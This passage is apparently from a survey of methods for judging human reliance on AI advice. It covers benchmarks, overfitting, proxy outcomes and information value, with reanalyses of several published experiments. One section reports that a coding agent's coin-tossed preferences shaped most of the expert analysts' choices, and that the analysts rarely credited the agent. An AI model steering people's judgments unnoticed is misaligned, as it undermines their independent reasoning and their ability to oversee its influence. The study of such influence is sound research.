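To find the benchmark, the researcher needs to know how often the AI is right among cases with the same signals. With scans or free text, nearly every case is different. If the researcher treats 100 images as 100 different signals, each signal has occurred once, with one outcome, so the estimated agent knows the answer to every image. This is *overfitting*, where an estimate fits the random variation in one data set as well as the underlying pattern.

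In the example, the overfitted agent would side with whoever was right in each of the 40 disagreements and score 54 + 40 = 94. With a quota of 28, it would follow the AI in the 24 disagreements where the AI was right and in 4 where it was wrong, and score 90. The table compares this calculation with the correct one and with one that leaves out image quality.

| What the estimated agent can tell apart | Benchmark | Constrained benchmark | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss | Appropriate reliance level |
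|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the two answers | 78 | 75.6 | 2.4 | −1.0 | 100% |
| The answers and image quality (correct) | 84 | 81.6 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 50% |
| Every single image | 94 | 90 | 4.0 | 13.4 | 60% |

Overfitting brings back the problem of judging by hindsight. The overfitted agent follows the AI exactly when the AI turns out to be right, the same standard by which people are judged under the usual definition of appropriate reliance. Most of the extra loss is counted as discrimination loss, so a researcher who used this benchmark would blame the person's choice of cases for 8.4 points that nobody could have earned.

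An agent that can distinguish too few cases causes errors in the other direction. In the first row, the person beats the constrained benchmark, and their discrimination loss is negative. They also seem to trust the AI too little, because an agent who can't see the image quality would always follow the AI.

### Upper and lower bounds

Guo and colleagues use the overfitted figure as an upper bound on the benchmark. Collecting more data doesn't lower this bound if every new case is also unique.

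The researchers get a lower bound by sorting similar cases into groups and treating each group as a single signal. An agent who sees only the group can't do better than one who sees the whole case, because the better-informed agent could always do the grouping itself. They form the groups with k-means, an algorithm that divides cases into a chosen number of groups, k, so that the cases within each group are as alike as possible. With too many groups, the estimate overfits again, so they use *cross-validation*, learning the best choice for each group from one part of the data and testing it on the rest. They look for a k that gives a high payoff without a large drop on the test cases.

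The blurred disagreements illustrate the trade-off. The person is right in 65% of them, and the agent has to learn from the data to side with the person.

| Blurred disagreements per group | Agent's average accuracy on the cases it learned from | On new cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 54.5% |
| 5 | 72% | 58% |
| 20 | 66% | 62% |
| Probabilities known | 65% | 65% |

The agent picks whichever adviser happened to do better in each group, so its accuracy on the original cases is too high. Its accuracy on new cases is too low because chance sometimes leads it to pick the worse adviser. The true figure always lies between these two averages, and larger groups narrow the gap, as long as the cases in a group are alike.

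*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) turns this into a fixed procedure. The algorithm tries many different numbers of groups and keeps the grouping with the highest payoff among those whose payoff on the test cases is less than 0.01 below their payoff on the training cases. If no grouping passes, the algorithm returns no estimate, which seems better than returning a bad one.

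They also warn that people who saw the original cases may outperform a benchmark based on groups. The negative discrimination loss in the table above is an example. They recommend showing participants the same grouped signals that the benchmark uses, but even a composite image of each group wouldn't be enough if the AI still worked from the originals, because its prediction could carry information that the composite lacks. Few radiologists would agree to read an average of several scans, so in practice the grouped benchmark is better treated as a lower bound on the best achievable performance.

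Bounds on the benchmark aren't bounds on each loss. In the example, the discrimination loss changes between the first two rows, but the reliance loss doesn't. Using only the upper bound will make the discrimination loss look large in almost any experiment with unique cases, even if participants chose as well as anyone could. Guo and colleagues use the upper bound in their main reanalyses, including one of law-school admission questions, so it matters that they repeated these with grouped signals and reached the same conclusions.

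### Fitted models and margins of error

Another option is to train a statistical model to predict the outcome from all the signals and use its probabilities as the agent's beliefs. The researcher then needs to check that the model is *calibrated*, meaning that events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Suppose a model puts the AI's chance of being right at 95% in clear disagreements and 15% in blurred ones, when the true figures are 85% and 35%. A benchmark calculated from the model's probabilities would be 54 + 19 + 17 = 90, which is six points too high. Scoring the model's choices against the outcomes of new cases would give 84, because the overconfidence doesn't change which adviser the model rates as more likely to be right.

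A good model has to be calibrated, but it also has to separate the cases where the AI is more likely to be right from those where the person is. A model that put the AI's chance of being right at 60% in all 40 disagreements would be perfectly calibrated, but an agent who relied on it would never side with the person on blurred images and would score only 78. A researcher can never rule out that a better model would separate the cases further, so the score on new cases is another lower bound.

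Researchers often also fit a model to the participants' behaviour. Wu and colleagues use regressions that account for differences between participants and for trial order, because raw averages mix these effects with the one being studied. They warn that a model fitted too closely to one group of participants won't predict how a new group would score.

To estimate the margin of error, Guo and colleagues use *bootstrapping*. They draw many random samples from the 4,000 rows, repeat all the calculations on each sample and look at how much the results vary. Bootstrapping doesn't correct for overfitting. If every case is unique, the agent can infer the answer from the case in every sample too, so the interval is narrow even though the benchmark is much too high. Drawing whole participants is also safer than drawing single rows, since 20 decisions by one person tend to resemble each other.

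### Information that only the person has

Participants may know things that the researcher didn't record, like the doctor who noticed that a patient looked unwell. Guo, Ustun and Hullman use people's unaided decisions as a stand-in for this private information. They calculate the best score an agent can get using the recorded features, then recalculate it with the unaided decisions included. If the score rises, people knew something that wasn't in the features, and the higher score becomes the benchmark.

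The 2024 framework already includes the person's first judgment among the signals, so it makes this correction automatically. But a yes-or-no judgment can leave out much of what someone knows. Suppose the researcher in the 100-image example never recorded image quality. An agent scores 78 with the AI's answers alone and still scores 78 when given the person's first answers too, so the test detects no private information. Yet the person can see which images are blurred, and knowing this adds 6 points to the score of an agent that already has both sets of answers.

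Asking people how confident they are in their first judgment would help here. The person alone is right on 30 of the 50 clear images and 40 of the 50 blurred ones. If the person knew this and reported 60% confidence on clear images and 80% on blurred ones, we could tell from the reports which images were blurred, and the benchmark would return to 84.

The payoff may also be unclear. For this case, Guo, Ustun and Hullman propose a worst-case analysis that takes the lowest information value across the V-shaped scoring rules, each of which represents a different threshold for acting. Their formula covers all thresholds from 0 to 1, so the lowest value is always zero, because someone with a threshold of zero would act whatever the signal was and gains nothing from it. The analysis is useful only if the researcher first limits it to thresholds that a real decision-maker might have.

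### When the gap is the person's error

*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025, the published version of their 2024 paper) sets a condition for concluding that people who fall short of the benchmark reasoned badly. A rational agent who perfectly perceived everything the participants were given must be able to work out the best decision. Participants therefore need to know what they can choose, what might turn out to be true, how the researcher will score them, and enough about how the signals relate to the outcome.

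Hullman and colleagues illustrate the condition with an imagined study of flight bookings. For each of 20 flights, participants see the flight's details, an AI's prediction of whether it will be delayed, and the AI's confidence. They start with $10 and lose 50 cents each time they book a delayed flight or turn down one that is on time. Those who also see explanations follow wrong advice more often, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

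The participants, however, never learned how common delays are, and the confidence figure doesn't take account of whether the AI predicted a delay. Suppose the AI shows 80% confidence on 100 flights and is right about 80 of them. It predicts a delay for 20 flights, of which 8 are late, and no delay for 80, of which 72 are on time. A participant who booked all 100 would be right 84 times, more often than the AI. But they couldn't tell from the screen that a delay warning is right only 40% of the time, so it would be unfair to call them biased for following it. The researchers could fix this by showing 40% confidence for the delay warnings and 90% for the other predictions, and by explaining what the figures mean.

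Of the 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions mentioned earlier, only 7 met this condition throughout and 3 met it in part. Another 25 didn't meet it at all, and 4 described their instructions too vaguely to judge. Hullman and colleagues also found that just 7 of the 39 clearly used the same scoring rule to pay participants as to evaluate them. Some researchers told participants how accurate the AI was on its test data, then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different. The studies date from 2018 to 2021, so current practice may be better.

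When an experiment meets the condition, researchers can start to ask which of the four sources described earlier, from wrong starting beliefs to a poor choice of action, caused the loss. Hullman and colleagues add that people may have misunderstood the task, which can contribute to all four. Every test for a particular bias therefore also tests whether participants understood the instructions.

Researchers can rarely describe the whole joint distribution to participants, but they can show them practice cases with the answers. The fair standard is then a rational agent who has seen only those cases. In the 100-image example, an agent who began with no idea which adviser was better and practised on five clear and five blurred disagreements would score about 82.2 on average, because the better adviser is sometimes wrong in most of the five cases. The short practice would then account for 1.8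 of the 7.4 points that the person loses. If participants also get feedback after each decision, the rational agent keeps learning too, so the standard rises during the session.

Doctors and judges bring their own knowledge to a task and are not given a joint distribution, so this condition may seem too strict. Hullman and colleagues reply that a researcher who relies on such knowledge is partly measuring whether people's prior beliefs happen to match the researcher's data. They suggest including each person's own prediction among the signals, as the 2024 framework does. They also accept that a randomised experiment that doesn't meet the condition can still show that AI advice improved decisions.

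The condition therefore limits conclusions about people more than it limits the measurement. If doctors lose points because nobody has told them when the AI tends to fail, those points are still worth recovering and the split can still help find them, but the loss doesn't show that the doctors are biased.

### Whether careful reading pays

People may also fall short because doing better wasn't worth the effort. In the car-park example, reading the chart perfectly raised the expected payment by only 2.5%. Paying more per point wouldn't raise this percentage if every decision has to pay at least zero. The worst score is −100, so the fixed payment must cover 100 points. Someone who never looks at the chart keeps about 92 points' worth of that payment on average, and reading the chart perfectly adds only 2.27 points' worth. To give people a stronger reason to look, the researcher would have to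 raise the payments overall, let losses carry over between decisions or choose nights when the chart makes more difference.

The 100-image example has a similar problem. At 50 cents per correct decision, someone who judged 20 images could expect $7.80 for always copying the AI and $8.40 for combining the signals perfectly. A participant who copied the AI to save time would have a reliance loss of 6 points per 100 images, even though the extra 60 cents may not be worth the work. Hullman and colleagues note that some researchers doubt whether paying participants for performance helps much. Hullman and colleagues argue that we should expect such payments to make little difference when the signals add little to the expected payoff.

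Stronger incentives can make people rely less on AI advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The AI's advice was deliberately wrong. People with access to it almost never declined, and they were right about a third as often as people without it. When the researchers rewarded accuracy and penalised mistakes, participants sought and followed the advice less and gave more accurate answers. But they still declined far less often than people without the AI, so weak incentives explain only part of the effect.

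The advice in these experiments was always wrong, so the best reliance level was zero and participants had no good recommendations to tell apart from bad ones. The results show that incentives can reduce reliance, but not whether they also reduce discrimination loss.

### Outcomes that stand in for the truth

All these calculations treat the recorded outcome as the truth. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022), in *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, point out that this outcome is often only a proxy for what the decision-maker cares about. Pretrial risk scores predict re-arrest and tend to rate young defendants as high-risk. Judges sometimes override these scores because they regard youth as a reason for leniency. If the defendant is then re-arrested, the decision counts as under-reliance, even though the judge wasn't trying to predict re-arrest.

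A child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, raises the same difficulty. It predicts whether a child will be placed in foster care within two years, but the social workers who use it are trying to judge whether the child is in danger now.

A poor proxy can reverse the result of the split. Suppose the person is right in 13 of the 20 blurred disagreements, but the records wrongly mark the AI as right in 8 of those 13. The AI appears to be right in 15 of the 20. The appropriate reliance level rises from 50% to 100%, and the person's sound habit of trusting their own judgment on blurred images looks like a serious mistake. Training based on this result would make their real decisions worse.

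Guerdan and colleagues describe two further problems that arise because past decisions shaped the data. A decision can change the outcome, as when an investigation connects a family with help and so prevents the abuse that a social worker rightly feared. A decision can also determine whether anyone observes the outcome. Courts learn whether released defendants reoffend, but not whether detained ones would have. A benchmark estimated from released defendants therefore describes people whom judges considered fairly safe, perhaps for reasons missing from the file.

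Many laboratory studies avoid these problems by asking participants to predict things like house prices or the nutrients in a meal, where nobody's past decision affected the answer. That makes the losses easier to measure, but a reliance level that is appropriate for house prices may not be appropriate for child welfare.

### Advice that changes what people look up

The benchmark also assumes that the person has the same information with or without the AI. The treatment example in *Does AI Help or Harm?* violates this assumption. The AI identifies severe cases perfectly, and once it has ruled one out, the doctor has too little to gain from a test. She therefore stops testing and withholds treatment from all patients without severe cases, including those who would have benefited slightly.

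The paper proves that advice can't make decisions worse in this way when the outcome has only two possible values, whatever the actions and payoffs. The proof assumes that the decision-maker is rational and that the cost of information depends on how much it reduces her uncertainty. This is reassuring for the yes-or-no tasks in most of the examples here, but the outcome must have two values, not just the decision. The doctor only decides whether to treat, but the proof doesn't cover her case because her patients can be in three different states.

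Advice can also redirect attention. In another example, a decision-maker sorts cases into three urgent categories, worth 30 points each when correct, and a routine one worth 5. On four days out of five, say, the advice makes a routine case look more likely. She then puts less effort into telling the urgent categories apart, and her average payoff before subtracting effort falls by about 0.6%. This small loss comes from a rational response to accurate advice. Making advice more informative can worsen decisions before it improves them, because the advice may discourage checking before it is good enough to replace checking.

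If an experiment records only answers, the benchmark doesn't include what a skipped test would have revealed, and the person may appear to have lost nothing. The paper therefore recommends recording follow-up tests, searches and other checks along with the final decision. A comparison group without AI advice would show how many of these checks people would otherwise have made.

### Decisions without a right answer

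Some decisions have no recorded outcome because no single answer is correct. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial of such decisions, in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The analysts were evaluating an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). They had to choose, for example, whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent, and either is reasonable.

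In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report that they tossed a coin to decide which of two defensible options the agent would favour. Across four analytical decisions, the analysts, who didn't know about the coin toss, chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When the researchers later asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

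None of the losses described so far can be calculated here, because without an outcome there is no payoff and so no benchmark. Herdağdelen and colleagues make a similar point about research on over-reliance, which normally assumes that decisions have a right answer. But the coin toss lets them measure influence without asking for a first judgment. The share of analysts who picked a given option was 72 percentage points higher when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. If nobody deliberately went against the agent, its preference determined about 72% of the decisions, and the analysts would have made the other 28% the same way whichever option it favoured.

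The analysts may still have chosen well, because an analyst loses nothing by taking the agent's suggestion when two options are equally good. Any harm would appear across many analyses, when experts who would have made different assumptions all adopt those of the same agent, so even an accurate score for each decision would not detect it.

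## What the split shows in real experiments

Guo and colleagues applied their two frameworks to five existing data sets with known right answers. In 2024 they reanalysed three experiments on AI advice, separating reliance loss from discrimination loss. In 2025 they measured the information value of human and AI judgments about deepfake videos and chest X-rays. All the human decisions and AI models date from before 2025, so the results illustrate the method rather than describe current systems.

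### Fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine TripAdvisor hotel reviews from fakes written by paid crowdworkers. A simple classifier based on word counts got 87% of the test reviews right. Each participant judged 20 reviews for 5 cents apiece, with a 40% bonus for correct answers, and each condition had 80 participants.

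| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Only the review | 51.1% |
| The AI's answer | 61.9% |
| The AI's answer and similar example reviews | 69.7% |
| The AI's answer and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| The AI's answer and a statement that it is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| (AI alone) | 87% |

Lai and Tan concluded that people do better the more the AI influences them, but that they give up some control over the decision.

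In their reanalysis, Guo and colleagues found that always following the AI would have scored higher than every group of participants and every constrained benchmark, which is the score of a rational agent who follows the AI only as often as the participants did. The rational benchmark was only slightly higher than the AI's score, so the experiment had almost no room for complementary performance. Guo and colleagues therefore consider it poorly suited to studying complementary performance.

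A rough calculation shows why, assuming that unaided people's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. In 100 reviews, the AI makes 13 mistakes, and people get about 6.6 of those reviews right. An agent choosing between the two answers could gain at most 6.6 points over the AI alone, and only by knowing exactly which reviews those were. Participants who saw highlighted words overruled the AI on 21.3 of every 100 reviews. Even if these had included all 6.6, the AI would have been right on the other 14.7, and the participants would have scored 78.9. They actually scored 72.5, barely above the 71.2 expected from overruling the AI equally often at random.

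The main conclusion holds even though Guo and colleagues used the overfitted upper bound on the benchmark. If this inflated benchmark is only slightly above the AI's score, the true benchmark must be at least as close to that score. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusion after grouping similar reviews.

Guo and colleagues' comparison of the conditions is less secure. Highlighted words and the accuracy statement led to similar reliance losses, but the discrimination loss was smaller with the statement. They suggest that knowing the AI's accuracy helped people tell when to follow it. But the statement was the same for every review, so it couldn't show people which of the AI's answers were wrong. At most, it could have helped them decide how sure to be before overruling the AI.

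Lai and Tan also tried false accuracy figures. People followed the AI more even when told it was 50% accurate than when given no figure, though the effect largely disappeared when Lai and Tan added that this meant 5 correct answers out of 10. People seem to have taken any figure partly as an endorsement. The two groups' scores differ by only 2.1 points, and with 1,600 answers per group, chance would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five.

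Another difficulty is that the participants who saw the AI's answer never gave a first judgment. Guo and colleagues substitute a random draw from the distribution of human answers to the same review, so the measured reliance level also includes agreement by chance. Someone who ignored the AI and guessed would still match it in about half of the reviews where the substitute answer differed from the AI's, which would give them a measured reliance level of around 50%.

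### Law-school admission questions

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in earlier studies explanations improved the team's results, but the AI alone would have done better still. To avoid using an AI that was much better than people, they chose tasks for *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

One task used 20 four-option logical-reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test. The AI, a language model trained on similar questions, answered 13 correctly (65%), and people averaged 67% in a pilot. Each condition had around 100 participants. Everyone with AI help saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an argument for the AI's answer, some saw arguments for its top two answers, and some saw the second argument only when the AI was unsure. The researchers adapted the arguments for the correct options from a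 test-preparation book and wrote arguments for the wrong ones, so a wrong recommendation could come with a persuasive argument.

Every assisted group outperformed both the AI and unaided people. Participants who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence got 20.1% more questions right than those without help. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further, because they raised it when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues saw this as a sign of over-reliance.

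Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than the rational agent did in every condition. However, the constrained benchmarks were very close to the rational benchmark, so following the AI too often caused little reliance loss. Most of the participants' loss was discrimination loss. The teams beat the baseline but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Explanations didn't significantly reduce either loss.

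The two papers disagree less than this suggests, because they use "over-reliance" differently. Bansal and colleagues use it to mean accepting wrong advice, which can result from following the AI in the wrong cases. The practical implications still differ. A general warning to trust the AI less would address only the smaller loss. Guo and colleagues would prefer explanations that help people see when the AI tends to be right over ones that only describe how it reached its answer.

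Bansal and colleagues had already tried something similar. They showed the second argument only when the AI was unsure, so that people would doubt the AI then. Participants agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but their accuracy didn't improve. One possible reason is that the AI was sometimes confidently wrong. Another is that people who doubted the AI still had to answer the question themselves. The split doesn't cover the second, because its agent only chooses between two existing answers and gains nothing from rejecting the AI if the person's own answer is also wrong.

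The four options may also help explain why the reliance loss was so small. If people are right 67% of the time, the AI is right 65% of the time, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they disagree on about 53 questions in 100. The AI is right on 21 of these, the person is right on 23, and both are wrong on 8. For an agent who knew the answers, following the AI on those 8 would not change the score, so any reliance level between about 41% and 55% would be equally good. Someone could therefore follow the AI considerably more often than necessary without losing anything.

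The upper bound is a bigger concern here than in the hotel study, because it inflates the discrimination loss. When Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with grouped signals, discrimination loss was still the main source of loss and reliance loss still modest. This is stronger evidence for which loss is larger than for their exact sizes, because with 20 questions it is hard to form large groups of similar questions. The AI was wrong on only seven questions, so any conclusion about when people should reject its advice depends on those seven, no matter how many participants answered them.

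A smaller complication is that Guo and colleagues count every correct answer equally, but participants' pay did not rise equally with each one. Participants earned 30 cents per correct answer, plus bonuses for reaching 30%, 50% and 85% accuracy. A 17th correct answer was therefore worth much more than a 16th, because it earned the 85% bonus.

### Predicting re-arrest

In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) studied whether people decide differently when they form a judgment before seeing the AI's. According to Berger and colleagues, who reused the data, 531 participants, none of them legal professionals, each predicted whether 40 offenders in Pennsylvania would be re-arrested. They learned the outcome for the first 14 and saw the AI's risk prediction for the rest. One group saw this prediction immediately, while participants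 in the other group made their own first and could then revise it. The AI was right in 67% of the cases that Berger and colleagues selected.

Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference between the two groups in accuracy or in the kinds of mistakes they made. Guo and colleagues report that the split did suggest a difference, because the group that judged first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. They infer that judging first helps people follow the AI at a better rate, but not necessarily in the right cases.

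They also found a slightly higher baseline in the group that saw the prediction immediately. Since the groups had similar raw scores, that group did worse relative to what it could have achieved. If both groups used the same AI, the baselines probably differ because the groups happened to see different profiles, and comparing scores with the baseline helps correct for that.

This is the least secure of the three reanalyses. In the appendix with grouped signals, Guo and colleagues write that the anchoring condition, in which people saw the prediction immediately, "can improve the reliance loss". That seems to be the opposite of their main result, although they also say the appendix confirms all their conclusions. The wording may be a slip, but it leaves the direction of the effect in doubt. The anchoring group also gave no first judgments, so its reliance level depends on substitute answers.

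Even if the main result is right, it gives little reason to expect that making people judge first will improve their decisions, because the group that judged first was not clearly more accurate. The stronger reason to collect a first judgment is that it shows whether someone changed their mind.

Participants also reported a probability of re-arrest for each profile. Guo and colleagues scored both these probabilities and the yes-or-no answers as one minus the squared error, and concluded that people are better at the probability task. The scoring rule makes this result almost inevitable, because someone who always reports 50% scores 0.75, while someone whose yes-or-no answers are right 67% of the time scores only 0.67.

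Comparing each kind of answer with people's unaided performance is more informative. With the AI's help, the probabilities improved but the yes-or-no answers hardly did. A prediction that moves someone's estimate from 20% to 40% may well make the estimate more accurate, but their answer is still "no". An experiment that recorded only yes-or-no answers would miss this part of the AI's influence.

### Deepfake videos

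The 2025 framework works for any kind of decision, so Guo and colleagues could apply it directly to probabilities. They used an experiment by Groh and colleagues (2022) on deepfakes, which are videos created or altered with AI. The 5,524 participants watched videos and reported how likely each was to be a deepfake, from 0% to 100%. They then saw a detection model's estimate and could revise their own. Guo and colleagues again scored the reports as one minus the squared error.

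They calculated what share of the available information each set of judgments contained:

share = (R(judgments) − R(∅)) / (R(all signals) − R(∅))

Here "all signals" means the AI's predictions, people's judgments before and after seeing those predictions, and seven features of the videos, such as blurriness or a flickering face. R(∅) is 0.75, the payoff from always reporting 50%.

| Judgments | Share of the available information value |
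|---|---|
| AI's predictions | about 65% |
| People's first judgments | about 15% |
| People's judgments after seeing the AI's prediction | about 30% |

The assisted judgments contained less than half as much information as the AI's predictions, even though participants had those predictions in front of them.

Recalibrating the assisted judgments couldn't close this gap, because the 30% comes from their calibrated score, which is their score after perfect recalibration. The rest of the information is missing from the reports.

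Averaging is one way the AI's information could get lost. Suppose the AI predicts 80% or 20% equally often, and these predictions are accurate. A person with no useful information picks 80% or 20% at random, then reports the average of that number and the AI's prediction. Whenever the two numbers differ, the report is 50%, and someone who sees only the report can't tell which number the AI predicted. This happens in half of all cases, so the reports keep only half of the AI's information value. An agent would have to see the AI's prediction alongside the report to recover the other half.

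The calculation does pool all participants, so if they used the scale differently, recalibrating each person separately could recover part of the missing information.

The original accuracy figures are much more favourable to the team. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) lists them as 66% for people alone, 65% for the AI and 73% for people who had seen its estimate. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) also cites earlier findings that crowds informed by a machine can outperform either people or detectors alone.

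These accuracies don't explain why the AI's share is so large. If half the videos are fake and both kinds of error are equally common, yes-or-no answers have an information value of 0.023 at 65% accuracy, 0.026 at 66% and 0.053 at 73%. By this measure, people's answers contain about as much information as the AI's, and the assisted answers contain more than twice as much.

At least two things could explain the difference. The AI's exact percentages may show which of its predictions are reliable, and that information is lost when we count only right and wrong answers. Its 65% accuracy also comes from a separate set of test videos, and it may have done better on the videos participants saw.

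Overfitting may have contributed too. The AI always gives the same prediction for a given video. If only one video in the data received a prediction of 37%, an agent who had learned from those data would know the answer from that number alone. People's reports don't identify the video in this way because they vary from viewer to viewer. Guo and colleagues tested, for the X-rays but not for the deepfakes, how their estimates depend on the statistical model. The exact gap between 65% and 30% is therefore somewhat uncertain.

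Individual features of the videos also suggest how people and the AI differed. Knowing whether a face flickered would have added more to people's judgments than to the AI's predictions, so training people to notice flickering might help. Knowing whether the person in the video had dark skin would have added more to the AI's predictions, which means people's judgments already reflected more of that information. Guo and colleagues caution that the skin-tone label is a subjective visual judgment and that they don't use it to draw conclusions about causes or demographic groups.

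The features would have added nearly as much to people's judgments after they saw the AI's predictions as before, apart from a small change for flickering faces. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that people relied on the AI without processing the information in its predictions. But if people had copied the AI, their final judgments would have contained the same 65% of the available information as its predictions. They contained 30%, which fits better with people moving part of the way towards the AI's predictions or following them in only some cases.

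The participants also knew they were looking for deepfakes. In *Diverse Misinformation*, people who hadn't been told to look for them identified only 51% of videos correctly. According to *Is this real?*, some of Groh and colleagues' videos showed well-known politicians, which may have affected how well people did.

### Chest X-rays

Guo and colleagues compared radiologists' chest X-ray reports from a Boston hospital with the predictions of five image-recognition models. The outcome was whether two blood tests indicated a heart problem. They trained the models on 12,228 images and tested them on another 12,229. The radiologists had written their reports without AI help, and a rule-based program reduced each report to a label of positive, negative or uncertain.

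Each of the five models added at least 20% of the available information value to the radiologists' labels, and the labels also added information to every model. These results are a reason to try AI assistance and to find out what radiologists notice that the models miss.

The models score similarly on a common measure of accuracy, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the heart problem above a random patient without it. That chance was 76% for Inception v3, for example, and 78% for SwinTransformer. VisionTransformer added slightly more to the radiologists' labels than the other models did, and Inception v3 added slightly less. VisionTransformer stayed ahead at every threshold that Guo and colleagues tested. A hospital choosing among these five models to complement such labels therefore wouldn't need to decide how much worse a missed diagnosis is than a false alarm.

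Reducing the reports to three labels probably makes the models look more useful than they are. Suppose "uncertain" covers two equally common phrases, one followed by heart problems in 30% of cases and the other in 60%. Given only the label, the risk is 45%. A model that only separated the two groups would reduce the expected squared error in those cases by 0.0225. It would seem to add information that anyone who read the full report would already have.

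The radiologists also had a different task from the models. They were describing an image for other doctors, while the models had learned to predict these particular blood tests. The radiologists may therefore have been able to give some of the information the models added, if asked for the same prediction.

The estimates also depend on the statistical model that stands in for the rational agent's beliefs. Guo and colleagues estimated the information value of the X-ray data in three ways:

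| Statistical model | Average payoff | Calibration error | Estimated information value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.834 | 0.039 | 0.086 |
| Gradient boosting (many small decision trees) | 0.841 | 0.026 | 0.108 |
| Neural network | 0.853 | 0.036 | 0.076 |

The highest estimate is over 40% larger than the lowest. Guo and colleagues favour gradient boosting because it has the smallest calibration error. They prove that, when payoffs range from 0 to 1, relabelling the agent's decisions in hindsight could raise the estimate by at most twice the calibration error. For gradient boosting, this bound is loose: 0.052, nearly half of the estimated value. It also doesn't cover information that the statistical model failed to find.

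The neural network's result is puzzling, because it has the highest payoff but the lowest information value. For each model, the two figures should differ by the payoff without any signals, which should be the same for all three. Instead, the differences are 0.748, 0.733 and 0.777. Until someone explains this, the 20% figure is best read as a rough estimate.

Guo and colleagues say that their method can be extended to free-text reports. Repeating the analysis with the radiologists' full reports would show how much of the information the models added was already in them.

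## Whether information value predicts better team decisions

Information value measures what a rational agent could gain from a signal. A hospital that uses it to choose an AI model assumes that real doctors will gain more from a model with higher information value. Researchers have tested this assumption with AI models, explanations of their predictions, and written hints.

Explanations are a common way to try to improve AI advice, but the evidence that they help is weak. Guo, Ustun and Hullman note that roughly half of the studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis gave people an explanation, and that this did not significantly improve decisions on average. The explanations may have been poor or, as *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* points out, the tasks may have given them little potential to help.

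### Why an explanation adds nothing for a rational agent

A program usually computes an explanation from the features of the case and the AI's prediction. For a hotel review, it might highlight the ten words that did most to make the AI call the review fake. Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that an agent who already has the features and the prediction gains nothing from such an explanation. Informally, the proof has two steps:

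1. The agent could run the program itself. Whatever it could do after seeing the explanation, it could also do by working out the explanation first. Seeing it therefore can't raise the agent's best expected payoff.
2. The agent could ignore the explanation, so seeing it can't lower that payoff either.

The explanation is therefore a garbling of the features and the prediction. This is also true for programs that use random numbers, because those numbers contain no information about the outcome.

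By the same argument, the prediction itself adds nothing for an agent who has everything the AI used. In the 100-image example, the AI's answer is valuable because it depends on details of the image beyond the only two other signals, which are the person's first judgment and whether the image is clear. The proof also doesn't apply if the explanation uses information the agent can't see, such as a blood test that is in the AI's input but not on the doctor's screen.

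When people already have all the information, an explanation can help them only if they use that information imperfectly. Suppose each AI answer in the 100-image example came with a note stating whether the image was blurred. The benchmark would stay at 84, because anyone can already see the blur. But the person who scores 76.6 might start to overrule the AI on blurred images and could gain up to 7.4 points.

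Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe two kinds of people an explanation could help. Some misread the features, and may find the explanation easier to read. Others understand the case but choose carelessly, and the explanation may help them check the AI's answer against what they know. Someone who knows nothing about how the features or the AI's predictions relate to the outcome has no basis for judging the prediction or the explanation. They would need more direct information, such as the probability that the AI is right.

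Fok and Weld argued that explanations need to let people verify the AI's answer. Guo, Ustun and Hullman disagree, because a general statement about the AI's accuracy could help people make better use of what they know, even though it doesn't let them verify the answer in a particular case. This is a fair objection, but Fok and Weld were mainly concerned with complementary performance. A general statement can lead to complementary performance only if people have useful knowledge that the AI lacks and can tell when to apply it.

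### Three values of an explanation

To find out whether an explanation failed or never had much to offer, Guo, Ustun and Hullman define three quantities. R again stands for a rational agent's expected payoff:

| Value of an explanation | Definition | In the 100-image example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | R(all signals) − R(no signals) | 84 − 50 = 34 points |
| Human-complementary | R(all signals) − R(people's decisions without the explanation) | 84 − 76.6 = 7.4 points |
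| Behavioural | People's score with the explanation − their score without it | 3.4 points, if the explanation raised their score to 80 |

The theoretic value is the information value of all the signals together, so it is the same for every explanation. A researcher can use it to reject an unsuitable task before recruiting participants. In this example, the human-complementary value equals the belief loss. To measure the behavioural value, the researcher needs an experiment that assigns explanations at random.

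The behavioural value can exceed the theoretic value if people do very badly without the explanation. In the example, someone who improved from 40 to 80 would gain 40 points, more than the theoretic value of 34. Guo, Ustun and Hullman regard this as a sign of a badly designed task, because people who score below the best fixed action could improve just by learning how common the outcome is.

They illustrate the theoretic value with a doctor who decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy earns 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and not ordering one earns 0.5. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, they estimate a theoretic value of about 0.12, or a quarter of the baseline. This suggests explanations could help, but the estimate depends on the payoff of 0.5 for not ordering a biopsy. They chose that payoff for demonstration, and it makes a biopsy worthwhile only when the chance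 of disease is above 50%.

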